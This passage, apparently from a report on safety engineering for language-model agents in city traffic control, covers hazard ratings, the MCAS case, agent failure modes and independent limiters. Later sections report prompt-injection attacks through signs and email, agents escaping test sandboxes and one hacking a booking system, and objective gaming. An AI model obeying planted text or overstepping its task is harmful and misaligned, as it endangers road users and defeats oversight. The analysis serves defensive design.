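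The city can instead rate each command by severity, reversibility, time budget and reach (the number of sites one command changes at once). Staff can work out all four from the equipment and the road layout. They should rate the worst version of each command that the analysis found, because closing a lane would look like one of the agent's safest commands if they rated it by its normal use.

| Command at its worst | Severity | Reversibility | Time budget | Reach |
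|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green time too short at a junction | Delay | Operator restores the stored plan | Minutes | One junction |
| Night-time signal plan chosen during the morning rush | Delay, possibly for ambulances | Operator restores the plan, but queues clear slowly | Minutes | Up to 40 junctions |
| Ring-road speed limit set too high in fog | Deaths | Operator corrects the signs, but some drivers have already passed them | Seconds to minutes | A whole road |
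| Wrong tunnel lane closed | Deaths | None once a vehicle hits the stopped car | Seconds | One tunnel |

People can easily underestimate how much harm a wrong command can do when it reaches many junctions at once. Suppose the city extends the agent's signal authority from 40 junctions to 400, and the agent sends the night-time plan to all of them at eight in the morning. If 1,500 vehicles an hour pass through each junction and each waits an extra 30 seconds, drivers lose a total of 5,000 hours in the first hour. The real figure would probably be higher, because queues from one junction block the next, and those queues would also delay ambulances.

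A command like this can also put people in more danger than one that affects a single site. Suppose the bad plan has a one in 1,000 chance of causing an injury crash at any given junction, perhaps because impatient drivers run red lights. Across 400 junctions, assuming they are independent, the chance of at least one such crash is about one in three. A wrong lane closure with a one in ten chance of causing a crash would be less likely to hurt anyone. These probabilities are invented, and the lane closure could still be more dangerous if the tunnel crash would kill several people. But the example shows that rating commands by the harm at a single site can put them in the wrong order.

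Undoing the mistake takes longer too. An operator who needs a minute to restore each junction will need six hours and 40 minutes for all 400, unless the system can restore them together. The rate limit from the previous section may not help, because a command to a group of junctions could count as one. The city should count junctions instead.

Engineers sometimes combine ratings into a single score. *STPA Guide*, Berger's Finnish introduction to the method, covers the Risk Priority Number, which engineers usually calculate by multiplying scores for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. The city would do better to keep its four ratings separate. On a scale of one to five, multiplying severity by reach could give a score of five to both a deadly command at one site and a trivial command at hundreds. The deadly command may need a person's approval, whereas a cap on the number of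 sites would remove most of the danger from the trivial one.

### MCAS and the Boeing 737 MAX

Ratings go out of date when someone increases what a system can do. This happened with MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), a flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down without a pilot's command. The fullest account is the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and it harshly criticizes both Boeing and the FAA, but it draws many of its figures from Boeing's records.

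Boeing had fitted the 737 MAX with larger engines, mounted further forward and higher than on the previous model. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Engine thrust could then raise the nose further and cause a stall, in which the wings lose lift. MCAS was meant to counter this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

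On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. MCAS had activated more than 20 times while the pilots struggled against it. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 on board.

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, switching between them from flight to flight. In both accidents, a single sensor failure triggered MCAS, according to a House Transportation Committee fact sheet (2020).

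In its original design, MCAS worked only at higher speeds and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before the FAA certified the aircraft, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the maximum to 2.5 degrees. An international panel of aviation authorities later found that Boeing had not updated its certification plans and some of its safety documents to cover low-speed operation. Boeing says it told regulators about the wider operating range many times, and that FAA staff saw it in flight tests. Both accounts may be true, since regulators can hear about a change while the safety documents still describe the old design.

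The 2.5-degree limit applied to each activation, and MCAS could activate again after the pilots had corrected it, so the movements could add up.

Boeing also left pilots uninformed about MCAS. Hours after its managers approved the new design, a Boeing pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the Boeing pilot did. Boeing's chief executive later said the company wanted to give pilots what they needed to fly the aircraft without teaching them every system detail. Records of a 2013 meeting suggest Boeing also wanted to avoid extra certification work and pilot training. Staff planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing function because calling it new might lead to more of both.

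Pilots had very little time to respond to an MCAS activation. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing's records gave a typical response time of about four seconds. Boeing did not share the test result with the FAA. The test took place more than three years before Boeing increased MCAS's stabiliser movement.

Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for a military tanker, the KC-46. That version could move the stabiliser only once per activation and had less power to push the nose down. It took data from at least two sensors, and pilots could deactivate it by pulling back on the stick.

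#### Would a hazard analysis have helped?

An analyst using STPA would have written an entry such as "MCAS commands the nose down while the angle of attack is normal". Leveson and Thomas insist that the entry describe the real situation rather than the controller's model of it. This matters here because the faulty sensor showed a high angle, and MCAS responded correctly to that reading. Comparing the real angle with the reading leads the analyst to ask what happens when the only sensor in use is wrong.

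In December 2015, a Boeing employee asked whether a single sensor failure could affect MCAS. In June 2016, a colleague answered a similar question by saying, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down if the data were faulty. That same month, an engineer wrote that a pilot fighting repeated activations could end up with the stabiliser badly out of position, but did not otherwise consider it a safety issue. The House Transportation Committee also found that the chief project engineer approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

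A better list of hazards alone might therefore have changed little. The city should give every constraint a named owner, who must show that the constraint works before the agent goes live. Whoever approves the agent should also read the hazard list.

#### What carries over to AI agents

The same failures in setting limits could occur here in almost the same way. The city should limit the total effect of repeated commands, as it already does for green times, and rate a command again whenever its authority grows, even shortly before launch. A command that can kill should not depend on one source of information. Operators need to know which commands the agent can issue, and the city should measure how long they take to counter a wrong one, counting the slow responses as well as the typical ones. The city should also closely question any supplier who describes a new agent as a small addition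 to the existing signal software.

The comparison with MCAS is weaker for the causes of error. MCAS was a fixed program that did what its programmers had written, so engineers could trace the fault, and Boeing later redesigned it to use both sensors. A second road detector would protect the city's agent against a false reading, but not against misunderstanding a correct one. An agent built on a language model may also respond differently to the same message each time, so a successful test is weaker evidence of what it will do next.

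MCAS also had only one kind of command, whereas the agent can combine signal plans, speed limits and lane closures. But the city's junctions can return to fixed signal plans while staff work out what went wrong, an option the pilots lacked because an aircraft cannot stop in the air.

### Analysing an agent whose behaviour is open-ended

Some engineers will object that an agent can't be analysed this way because nobody can list everything it might do. They are right about its reasoning, which nobody can set out in advance.

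The tunnel control system, however, accepts only eight commands, two for each of the tunnel's four lanes. Closing the left lane beside a broken-down car in the right lane is equally dangerous whether a tired operator, a fixed program or a language model orders it. Staff can therefore list the unsafe commands without knowing how the agent chooses its commands.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies the four types to a system in which a language model is one of the controllers. The system helps write safety analyses, so the paper is evidence that the method can be used on a language model, but not that it prevents transport accidents. The hazards it found include an unlogged call to the model, a report emailed with unresolved errors, and a tampered description that steers the analysis. According to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), analysts have only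 recently begun to apply STPA to the most advanced AI systems, so there is little experience to draw on.

The answer to the objection also requires a narrow interface. If the agent could write any text on a road sign or email a work crew, the list of possible commands would be endless. This is another reason for the city to remove those permissions, as it did in its inventory.

Combinations of commands are harder to check. If each of 40 junctions has five stored plans, the number of possible combinations has 28 digits, far too many for staff to examine. They can instead set limits on the resulting traffic, for example by requiring that the queue outside the tunnel never reach back to the tunnel exit. This limit covers every combination that would cause such a queue, including those nobody thought of, provided that detectors can measure the queue and there is still time to act.

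The objection is strongest at the final step, finding the causes. *RL-STPA* (2026) adapts the method to controllers that learn by trial and error. It argues that the method's steps correspond clearly to engineered parts in traditional systems, but that analysts have to reinterpret them for trained neural networks. An agent built on a language model poses a similar difficulty. Staff can list and fix some causes of a wrong lane closure, such as the mismatch in lane numbering, but they should expect to miss others. The constraints therefore have to hold even when the agent goes wrong for a reason nobody listed.

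## How agents built on language models go wrong when they issue commands

A language model writes its answer piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation of the text so far. Other software then turns the answer into a command. Neither step checks whether a lane really has a car in it. A language model can therefore produce the unsafe commands in the hazard analysis for reasons that would rarely affect a fixed program. Researchers have measured some of these errors, but the evidence for others is only a plausible mechanism and a few examples.

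### Experiments with traffic signals

Most of the measurements come from simulated traffic signals. Researchers had already used these simulations for years to test reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. LLMLight, first released in 2023, instead gives a language model a description of the queues at a junction, and the model picks the next signal phase.

*SimTIO* (2026) describes a later system in which a language model inspected and corrected the choices of a controller trained by reinforcement learning, and another that searched for complete signal-control programs, using a simulator to score them. *EvoSignal* (2026) explains that having a model write the program in advance avoids the cost and delay of calling the model for every decision.

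Other researchers have kept the model in the control loop. In *A Dual Large Language Models Architecture with Herald Guided Prompts*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a system called HeraldLight on simulated road networks from Jinan, Hangzhou and New York, with 224 junctions in all. At each decision, the system picks one of four signal phases and a green time of up to 40 seconds. The amber and all-red times are fixed, so the model cannot shorten them.

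A forecasting module first estimates how long each queue will take to clear. A small language model, trained on decisions ChatGPT made in the same simulator, then chooses the signal phase and its length. ChatGPT also reviews the small model's outputs and corrects faulty ones, and the researchers train the model further on these corrections. They compared the system with fixed-time signals, simple queue-based rules, controllers trained by reinforcement learning and general-purpose language models.

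On the busier of two Hangzhou datasets, the small model without this reviewer produced faulty outputs in 558 of 6,048 decisions, or 9.23%. The full system produced them in 9 of 5,525, or 0.163%. At the same rates, the invented city's agent, which issues 500 commands a day, would issue about 46 faulty ones a day without the reviewer and about six a week with it.

The study counts an output as faulty if it is incoherent in context, is repetitive or breaks a constraint. A sensible command based on a wrong queue length would not count as faulty, so the true rate of bad commands could be higher.

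### A false or stale picture of the road

An agent's information about the road comes from the data it receives and from what its model learned in training, and both can be wrong. If a road detector stops updating, its last reading may look just like a new one. If a report omits which lane is blocked, the model may fill in a likely answer.

The review *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) warns about relying too heavily on training knowledge and trusting faulty sensors. It also cites tests on traffic-incident data in which language models invented details and had particular trouble with times. An agent that gets the time of a crash wrong might keep a lane closed long after the road is clear, or treat a new crash as an old one.

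In a control room, these errors look like commands that would be reasonable in a different situation. *Trustworthy Data- and ML-Ops for Intelligent Transportation Systems and Logistics* (Cinà, Scodeller and colleagues, 2026) lists outdated route advice, inefficient traffic control and late emergency responses among the effects of delayed information. The missing speed restrictions on the Cambrian Coast line show that older automation has the same weakness. A language model may also replace missing information with something plausible, so nobody notices the gap.

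The city's rule that detector readings must be less than 60 seconds old would catch a frozen detector that reports accurate timestamps, but not an invented lane closure.

Sources can also contradict each other. The police may report a blocked lane while the camera shows an empty one, perhaps because it points the wrong way. An agent has to notice the conflict and either find out more or ask someone. Sabir and colleagues reviewed 42 families of studies, and none fully tested this ability. A full test would give a system conflicting or missing evidence from traceable sources and measure how its handling of that evidence affected the result. A supplier that says its agent "resolves conflicting data" should therefore have to show its own tests.

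### A valid command with the wrong details

A tunnel control system will accept a command to close the left lane even if the broken-down car is in the right lane. Checking the command's format will not catch this error, because the wrong lane number is also in a valid format.

Agents can also issue wrong commands by confusing units or time zones. If an agent sets a limit of 50, intended as km/h, on signs that work in miles per hour, drivers will see a limit equivalent to 80 km/h. A roadworks notice may give a start time of 22:00 in British Summer Time, while the control system runs on Universal Time, an hour behind. If the agent copies the time without converting it, the closure starts an hour after the crew starts work.

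*Large Language Models in Transportation Systems Management and Operations* describes two systems whose answers were more often well formed than correct. One turned road images into standard warning messages for vehicles. The messages usually had the right format, but the system was poor at identifying the status of the lanes. The other, an agent tested on 7,098 route-planning requests in MobilityBench, delivered an answer 84.38% of the time but produced a valid plan only 69.09% of the time, so nearly a fifth of its delivered answers were unusable. Neither system issued control commands, so these results are weak evidence of how often an agent would close the wrong lane.

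These mistakes may be hard for an operator to spot. Unlike an incoherent answer, the command "close lane 2" looks normal unless the operator already knows that the car is in lane 1.

### Improving one measure at the expense of another

A city wants its agent to keep traffic moving safely, but the supplier needs something easier to measure, such as average travel time. Anything this measure leaves out can get worse without affecting the score.

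On the busier Hangzhou data, HeraldLight had the shortest average travel time of any method compared, at 298 seconds. The average with DynamicLight, a specialist controller trained by reinforcement learning, was 315 seconds. But vehicles waited at junctions for an average of 120 seconds with HeraldLight and 54 with DynamicLight. Even with ordinary fixed-time signals, the average wait was only 73 seconds. Guo and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. HeraldLight may clear the main queues quickly and leave a smaller number of drivers waiting for a long time.

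None of the study's three measures covers pedestrians. The best evidence on pedestrians comes from reinforcement learning. *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* (2026) simulated heavy traffic during morning school hours. Its controller had the shortest average vehicle delay, but pedestrians waited 78 seconds on average, compared with 72 under a rival method. A method that concentrated on coordinating vehicles could not manage pedestrian movements. This matters for safety as well as fairness, because people may cross on red after a long wait.

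Traffic signals can sometimes shorten waits for pedestrians and vehicles at once. *Joint Pedestrian and Vehicle Traffic Optimization in Urban Environments using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a controller to optimize signals for both. At normal demand, waits fell from 5.9 seconds under conventional signals to 2.1 for pedestrians, and from 31.3 to 20.8 for vehicles. But the conventional signals ran on fixed timings, so some of the improvement may come simply from responding to traffic.

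Emergency vehicles raise the same issue. VLMLight, a system that uses camera images, cut their waiting time at one simulated junction from 22.04 seconds under a specialist controller to 7.48, but ordinary traffic took longer to get through. SignalClaw, which uses a language model to write control rules in advance, reduced average delay but responded to an emergency less effectively than a handwritten rule. A city may well accept slower traffic to let an ambulance through. It should decide how much delay is acceptable and write that into the agent's objective, because an instruction like "keep traffic moving safely" leaves the decision to the model.

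### Answering too slowly

A correct command can still be useless if it arrives late. The table gives response times for four signal-control systems. The HeraldLight figure comes from Guo and colleagues, and the others come from *Large Language Models in Transportation Systems Management and Operations*.

| System | Reported time | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| LLMLight | 3.53 seconds for one request, 5.31 for ten together | Four high-end processors |
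| VLMLight | 9.35 to 11.48 seconds | Five high-end processors, simulated junctions |
| HeraldLight | 9.09 seconds on average for about three requests together | One processor, simulated junctions |
| Traffic-R1 | Under 2 seconds on average | Central server in a live pilot |

VLMLight has a 13-second window for each decision. Its slowest reported average leaves about a second and a half for everything else, including getting the images, checking the command and sending it. The figures for LLMLight also exclude those steps.

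Average response times don't show the slowest responses, which matter more in transport control. An agent may receive the most requests during a major incident, when police messages, camera alerts and detector alarms arrive together. If it runs on a shared server, other users can also slow it down.

A model can probably take ten seconds to choose a signal plan that will run for half an hour, but that is too long for some of the commands in the tunnel. The hazard analysis allowed 10 seconds between a car stopping and the first warning to drivers. A model that takes nine seconds leaves one second for a detector to register the car and for the signs to change. In those nine seconds, another car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 125 metres.

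A late command can also be wrong by the time it takes effect. The agent may order a longer green light for a queue that has since cleared, which keeps the side street waiting for no reason. A faster model would reduce this problem, but the city still needs to know the slowest response it can expect and what happens if the agent misses the deadline.

### Different commands for the same situation

Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different commands. Developers can reduce this variation by lowering a setting called temperature. *LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction* sets it to zero, which makes the model pick the most likely next word each time.

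This helps when the input is identical, which is rare in a traffic centre. One officer may write "car stopped in lane 2" and another "lane 2 obstructed, vehicle". A conventional program would receive the same code for both, but a language model may treat them differently. A supplier can also change the agent's behaviour overnight by updating the model. Guo and colleagues count faulty outputs but don't report how often the same queues led to different commands, so the city would have to measure this for its own agent.

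Some variation is harmless, since two signal plans may work equally well. Variation becomes a problem when operators can no longer predict what the agent will do, or when the agent keeps changing its decisions.

### How switching can make a stable system unstable

Suppose the city has two programs that set speed limits on the ring road. One holds traffic back to protect the tunnel, and the other tries to clear the road quickly. Either program would settle the traffic if left running, but each switch between them first disturbs it, as some drivers brake and others speed up. If the agent keeps switching before the previous disturbance has faded, the disturbances can build up and keep the traffic from settling, even if each switch looked sensible.

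Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, calculate how long an agent should wait between switches. For each controller, they use a score that measures how far the system is from its settled state. While one controller is running, its score shrinks at a rate of at least γ. When the agent switches, the new controller's score can be up to ν times higher than the old one's. The system is certain to settle if the average time between switches, τ, is long enough for the shrinking to outweigh the jumps:

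τ > ln ν / γ

In the simulated example, γ is 0.609 per second and ν is 2.2, so the agent has to wait about 1.3 seconds on average between switches. If it switches every second, the score falls to 54% of its previous value and can then jump by a factor of 2.2, so it may end up 20% higher after each switch and six times as high after ten. If the agent switches every two seconds, the score falls by at least 35% each time.

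The simulation roughly agrees with the formula. The measured boundary is about 1.2 seconds in the paper's text but about 1.35 seconds in its chart caption.

Delay makes switching more dangerous because each controller responds to old information. To account for this, the paper subtracts an amount proportional to the delay from γ. With its numbers, a delay of 0.1 seconds raises the required wait between switches from 1.3 seconds to about 2.2, and a delay of 0.2 seconds raises it to about 7.2. Beyond a delay of roughly 0.25 seconds, no wait is long enough to guarantee stability. An agent that also retunes the controllers reduces this margin further. The formula is conservative, so a system that fails the test may still be stable.

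These times apply only to a small mathematical system that reacts within seconds. Traffic on a ring road takes minutes to respond, so the agent would have to wait much longer between switches, and a delay of one second would matter less.

One remedy is hysteresis, which thermostats use. A heater that turns on at 19°C and off at 21°C switches much less often than one that does both at 20°C. The agent would likewise change programs only when the other one looked clearly better. Eslami and Yu prove that, under their assumptions, a large enough gap guarantees a safe minimum time between switches. Their simulation did not include a language model, so it doesn't show how often one would switch. They also acknowledge that the quantities in their conditions may be hard to establish for a language model.

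### Going beyond the task

An agent may reach its goal in a way that nobody intended. If the city tells it to shorten the queue outside the tunnel, it could raise the speed limit on the ring road in fog or keep the traffic lights on every side street red. Either could shorten the queue, and the agent may have permission to do both.

According to Anadolu, AI agents broke out of a sealed environment during an OpenAI cybersecurity test in July 2026 and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic later disclosed that its own models had escaped test environments three times. None of these incidents occurred in a transport deployment.

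A smaller case from the same report is closer to what a traffic agent might do. An Australian man reportedly asked an agent to get him into a full Pilates class, and it hacked the booking system and cancelled another customer's place. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, cautions against treating every such incident as evidence of "rogue AI", and notes that AI companies benefit from hype about their systems. But an agent that isn't rogue can still cancel somebody else's booking if its goal doesn't mention other people and it has a way into the system.

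### Obeying instructions hidden in text or images

A language model receives instructions and data in the same form, so it has no fully reliable way to distinguish its operator's instructions from text in a document it is supposed to read. Someone can exploit this by planting an instruction in the document, which security researchers call prompt injection. Vision-language models accept images as well as text, so the instruction can also be on a sign in an image.

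*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) used edited photographs of real streets to test whether visible text can mislead a driving model. The model received six camera views and an order, and had to choose from a fixed list of driving actions. In one case, it was ordered to drive ahead but turned right because a roadside advertisement said to. In another, it drove on past a "Road Closed" sign. Telling a model to disregard all signs would not solve the problem, because it must still follow signs like the second one. With an added defence that judges whether visible text is relevant, the model chose correctly in both cases.

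The same paper repeated an earlier attack on a drone looking for an emergency landing site. Planted text led the undefended model to choose an unsafe roof. These are individual examples, so they show that the attacks can work but not how often they succeed.

*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports physical tests in which models had to choose movements such as stopping or turning. Planted text succeeded more than 80% of the time across the models. At night, the success rate ranged from 55% to 97%, so poor light offers little protection.

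The text channel is more relevant to the city's agent, which reads a control-room mailbox. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) inserted an irrelevant instruction into driving models' text input. Even a short instruction could override the camera images and make the output useless. The attack needed little technical skill.

An agent can act wrongly on a message even when no attacker is involved. A contractor might copy the traffic centre into an email that tells a colleague to close the left lane once the crew has arrived. A human operator would understand that the instruction is for the colleague and that the crew has not arrived yet. The agent might close the lane at once. Removing its permission to send messages would not prevent this, because it could still read the email and issue the command to close the lane.

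### Passing errors between agents

Some designs divide the work among several agents. One might read incident reports, a second choose a response and a third issue the commands. The second agent may see only a summary from the first. If a report says that a car "may have stopped near the tunnel" and the summary says "car stopped in tunnel", the second agent has no sign that the report was uncertain, and the third may close a lane because of an unconfirmed incident.

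*Large Language Models in Transportation Systems Management and Operations* warns that unclear interfaces can let errors from lost context and misunderstood outputs spread from one agent to the next. The warning is based on reasoning, not measurements from live transport control.

A second agent can also catch mistakes, and HeraldLight's drop from 9.23% to 0.163% is good evidence for this. But both of its language models use information from the same forecasting module, so if the forecast is wrong, the reviewer may approve a bad decision. Agreement between two agents is much more reassuring when they use separate sources of data, such as a camera for one and road detectors for the other.

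Several agents can also destabilise a system together, for example when one controls how often programs change while another adjusts their settings. Eslami and Yu point out that, in general, no single agent could then check whether the whole system is stable, because each has only part of the information needed for the calculation. Someone therefore has to set limits for all the agents.

### Where simulations show gains

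Despite these problems, language models can control simulated traffic well. HeraldLight had the shortest average travel time in all five Jinan and Hangzhou scenarios. It still beat its two strongest rivals when the researchers simulated extreme weather by reducing vehicles' speed, acceleration and braking. It also worked well on unfamiliar networks. Testing a version on a scenario it wasn't trained on usually added less than a second to average travel time.

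The size of the gain depends heavily on the comparison. The paper's headline figure, a 20.03% reduction in average travel time, includes results from the large New York network. In the five Jinan and Hangzhou scenarios, the improvement over DynamicLight ranged from 0.5% to 5.4%, and DynamicLight had shorter waits at junctions in all five. A buyer who saw only the headline figure would expect far more than the system might deliver on a smaller network.

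Performance also varies so much between language models that a city can learn very little about one from another's results. In one Jinan scenario, average travel time was 277 seconds with ChatGPT-4, which had no special training for the task, slightly better than the 283 seconds with a simple queue-based rule. With Hunyuan-Lite, another general-purpose model, it was 1,136 seconds, almost twice as long as when phases were chosen at random. Before its special training, HeraldLight's small model could not complete the busier Hangzhou test, even with the forecasting module.

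There is much less evidence from real streets. Traffic-R1 ran in a six-week pilot at ten junctions, alternating weekly with manual control during weekday evening peaks. Its developers reported an average queue of 31.3, compared with 34.5 under manual control, a reduction of about 9%. They did not give the unit. They also did not match traffic levels between the two conditions, so quieter weeks could explain some of the difference. Because experts approved the routine plans and supervised any changes during incidents, the pilot supports using a language model to advise experts but provides little evidence about direct action.

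Specialist controllers remain the baseline because they achieve similar results on ordinary traffic without most of these failure modes. They generally respond quickly and give the same output for the same input, and nobody can redirect them with an email. They can still act on bad data or neglect pedestrians, but engineers can test for those faults more easily. Sabir and colleagues favour specialist controllers for fast safety-critical loops, and would leave optimisation and hard constraints to independently checkable systems or accountable people.

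For routine signal timing, the city should ask any supplier to show that its agent outperforms a well-tuned specialist controller at the city's own junctions. The results should include pedestrian waiting times and slow responses.

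## Putting an independent limiter between the agent and the equipment

The city cannot foresee every reason its agent might close the wrong tunnel lane, but a limiter can stop the command from reaching the signals. A limiter is a separate, simpler mechanism that checks each command or the physical state and can block or replace what the agent orders. A language model may need several seconds and many police messages to decide that a lane should close, while a limiter needs only a few lines of logic to check that the neighbouring lane is open and has no stopped car in it. Engineers can test that logic against every combination of inputs.

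### Limiters that transport already uses

Railways have used limiters since the 1840s. In a mechanical signal box, the interlocking is a grid of steel bars that links the levers for the points and signals. When a signaller pulls one lever, a bar slides and blocks the levers for any conflicting movement. Later interlockings used relays, and then software. The interlocking also holds the points under a cleared route in place until the train has passed, or until the signaller has cancelled the route and any approaching train has had time to stop.

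Because of this, a railway can leave routine route setting to software without proving that the software will never request a conflicting route. An AI agent that could only request routes would be limited in the same way. But that limit would not apply if the agent could also authorise drivers to pass red signals, as the signaller did before the derailment near Bletchley.

Interlocking cannot make a driver stop at a red signal, so railways add train protection. The oldest kind, which the New York subway still uses, is a movable arm beside the track. When the signal is red, the arm strikes a valve on any passing train, which applies the emergency brake. The train starts braking only after it passes the signal, so it needs enough clear track beyond the signal to stop. More advanced systems calculate whether the train can still stop before the signal, and brake it if it is going too fast. In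 some of these systems, the driver enters the train's weight and brake type, and a wrong entry makes the calculation wrong.

At a road junction, the conflict monitor measures the voltage on the wires to the lamps, so it detects conflicting greens whether they come from a bad command, a software fault or a short circuit. In North America, technicians typically set the permitted combinations of greens with wire links on a removable card, which nobody can change over a network. If a forbidden combination lasts more than a fraction of a second, the monitor disconnects the controller and the signals flash until someone resets the monitor. Meanwhile, drivers give way to one another as they would at stop signs.

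These devices don't check whether a command is sensible. An interlocking will clear a route to the wrong city if the route is safe, and a conflict monitor will accept a plan that keeps a side street on red for ten minutes. But their protection doesn't depend on the signaller, driver or controller they limit. The city should require the same independence of its own limiter. The limiter should run on separate hardware, and the agent should have no login that can change the limiter's settings and no connection that bypasses it.

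The table shows some invented rules for the city's agent.

| Command | Limiter's rule | What the limiter reads | What it still lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close a tunnel lane | Reject if the neighbouring lane is closed or contains a stopped vehicle | Radar in the tunnel | Closing an empty lane for no reason |
| Set a ring-road speed limit | Reject any limit too high for the visibility | Roadside fog sensors | A limit so low that it causes a queue |
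| Choose a signal plan | Accept only plans approved for that time of day | A clock and the approved list | A poor choice among approved plans |
| Adjust a green time | Stay between the approved minimum and maximum | Settings in the roadside cabinet | Several junctions sending traffic to the same place |

### Runtime assurance

The limiter has to watch the physical state and act on its own to protect against the agent failing to send a needed command. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 student pilot who passed out in May 2016 while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds while his instructor radioed him to recover. An automatic system called Auto GCAS detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled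 up less than 3,000 feet above the desert.

Auto GCAS is an example of runtime assurance, in which a trusted mechanism checks a less trusted controller while the system is running and overrides it if necessary. The less trusted controller can be a person, as it was here, or an AI agent. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. According to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), it keeps the equipment under proper control even if the advanced controller has bugs. For an AI agent it would work like this:

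1. The agent's controller proposes a command. It can be as complicated as its designers like.
2. A simpler backup controller stands ready. Engineers have already verified that it can keep the system safe from a known range of starting states.
3. A monitor measures the current state and works out where the proposed command would take the system before the next check.
4. A switching rule lets the command through if the backup could still keep the system safe from there. Otherwise the backup takes over immediately.

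The switching rule has to look ahead because a system can be undamaged even when it is too late to prevent failure. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit the wall yet, but no controller can stop it in time.

This arrangement suits an agent built on a language model because the proof of safety does not involve the agent. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verifying safety gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the verification when the controller changes. If the supplier updates the model, the city has to retest the agent's performance, but the limiter's guarantee still holds. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) also treats runtime enforcement as a practical complement to testing when nobody can fully verify the learned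 part.

The backup controller is usually the difficult part, since one simple enough to verify may perform poorly. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that runtime checks can replace advance verification of the backup. In one of its case studies, neural networks controlling groups of F-16s occasionally produced unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions.

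### When the backup has to take over

Suppose an agent is driving a train towards a red signal, and the backup can only brake. The train's speed is v, and the brakes can slow it by b metres per second every second. The brakes take effect t seconds after the monitor's decision.

During the delay the train covers v·t. It then needs v/b seconds to stop. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so it covers another v²/(2b). The monitor therefore has to hand over to the backup while the remaining distance d still satisfies

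d > v·t + v²/(2b)

A train travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with b = 0.7 m/s² and t = 2 s, covers 60 metres during the delay and about 643 metres while braking, so the backup has to take over with at least 703 metres left. At half the speed, the train needs 191 metres.

The handover point depends heavily on the delay. If the limiter has to wait another five seconds for the agent before it can act, the train covers a further 150 metres, and the handover point moves back from 703 metres to 853. If the engineers overlook this delay and leave the handover point at 703 metres, the train will still be doing about 52 km/h when it reaches the signal. The limiter should therefore run on its own clock and never wait for the agent to answer.

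The formula also assumes that the train holds a steady speed during the delay. If the agent's last command was to accelerate at 0.5 m/s², the train will be moving at 31 m/s when the brakes take effect, and it will need about 747 metres in total to stop. A real limiter has to allow for the worst command the agent could have sent just before the handover, and for the distance the train covers between checks.

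The same reasoning works for slower systems. In the hazard analysis, the city required that the queue outside the tunnel never reach back to the tunnel exit. If that queue can grow by 60 metres a minute, and the fixed-time signal plan takes three minutes to stop it growing, the limiter has to switch to that plan while there are still more than 180 metres between the queue and the exit. These numbers are invented, and the city would have to measure its own in heavy traffic.

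### Control barrier functions

Full braking at the last moment is safe but abrupt. A control barrier function lets the limiter correct the agent's commands gradually. Engineers first define a safety margin, h, which is zero or more whenever the system is safe. For the train, h can be the remaining distance minus the distance in the formula above. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, show that a system that starts out safe will stay safe if each command keeps h from falling too fast. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) uses the simplest version of this condition:

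dh/dt ≥ −α·h

The left side is the rate at which the margin changes, and α is a positive number that the engineers choose. The margin may shrink, but it must shrink more slowly as it gets smaller, and it may not shrink at all once it reaches zero.

Suppose α is 0.1 per second and the train is moving at 30 m/s. With 300 metres of margin, the margin may shrink by at most 30 metres per second. Holding a steady speed shrinks it at exactly that rate, so the train may hold its speed but not accelerate. If it is still moving at 30 m/s with 150 metres of margin, it has to brake at about 0.33 m/s² or more. With no margin left, it has to brake at about 0.67 m/s², just under the 0.7 m/s² that its brakes can deliver.

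The limiter sends the command closest to the agent's order that still satisfies the inequality. If the agent orders acceleration with 300 metres of margin, the limiter holds the speed steady. If the agent is already braking hard enough, the limiter passes its command on unchanged.

Ames and colleagues add that the same condition returns a system to the safe range if noise or modelling errors push it out. This works only if the equipment has enough spare force. A train that is 50 metres short of its margin at 30 m/s would have to brake at 0.78 m/s², which is more than its brakes can deliver.

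Barrier functions have other drawbacks. The correction can switch rapidly between values, as Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses systems that the filter causes to stop in the wrong place or go round in a loop. For example, a vehicle could stay stopped in front of an obstacle because the agent keeps ordering it forward and the limiter keeps blocking the command. The method also needs an equation for how each command changes the margin. Engineers have good equations for how a train brakes, but only rough ones for how drivers across a whole city behave.

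### Training a guardrail to recover

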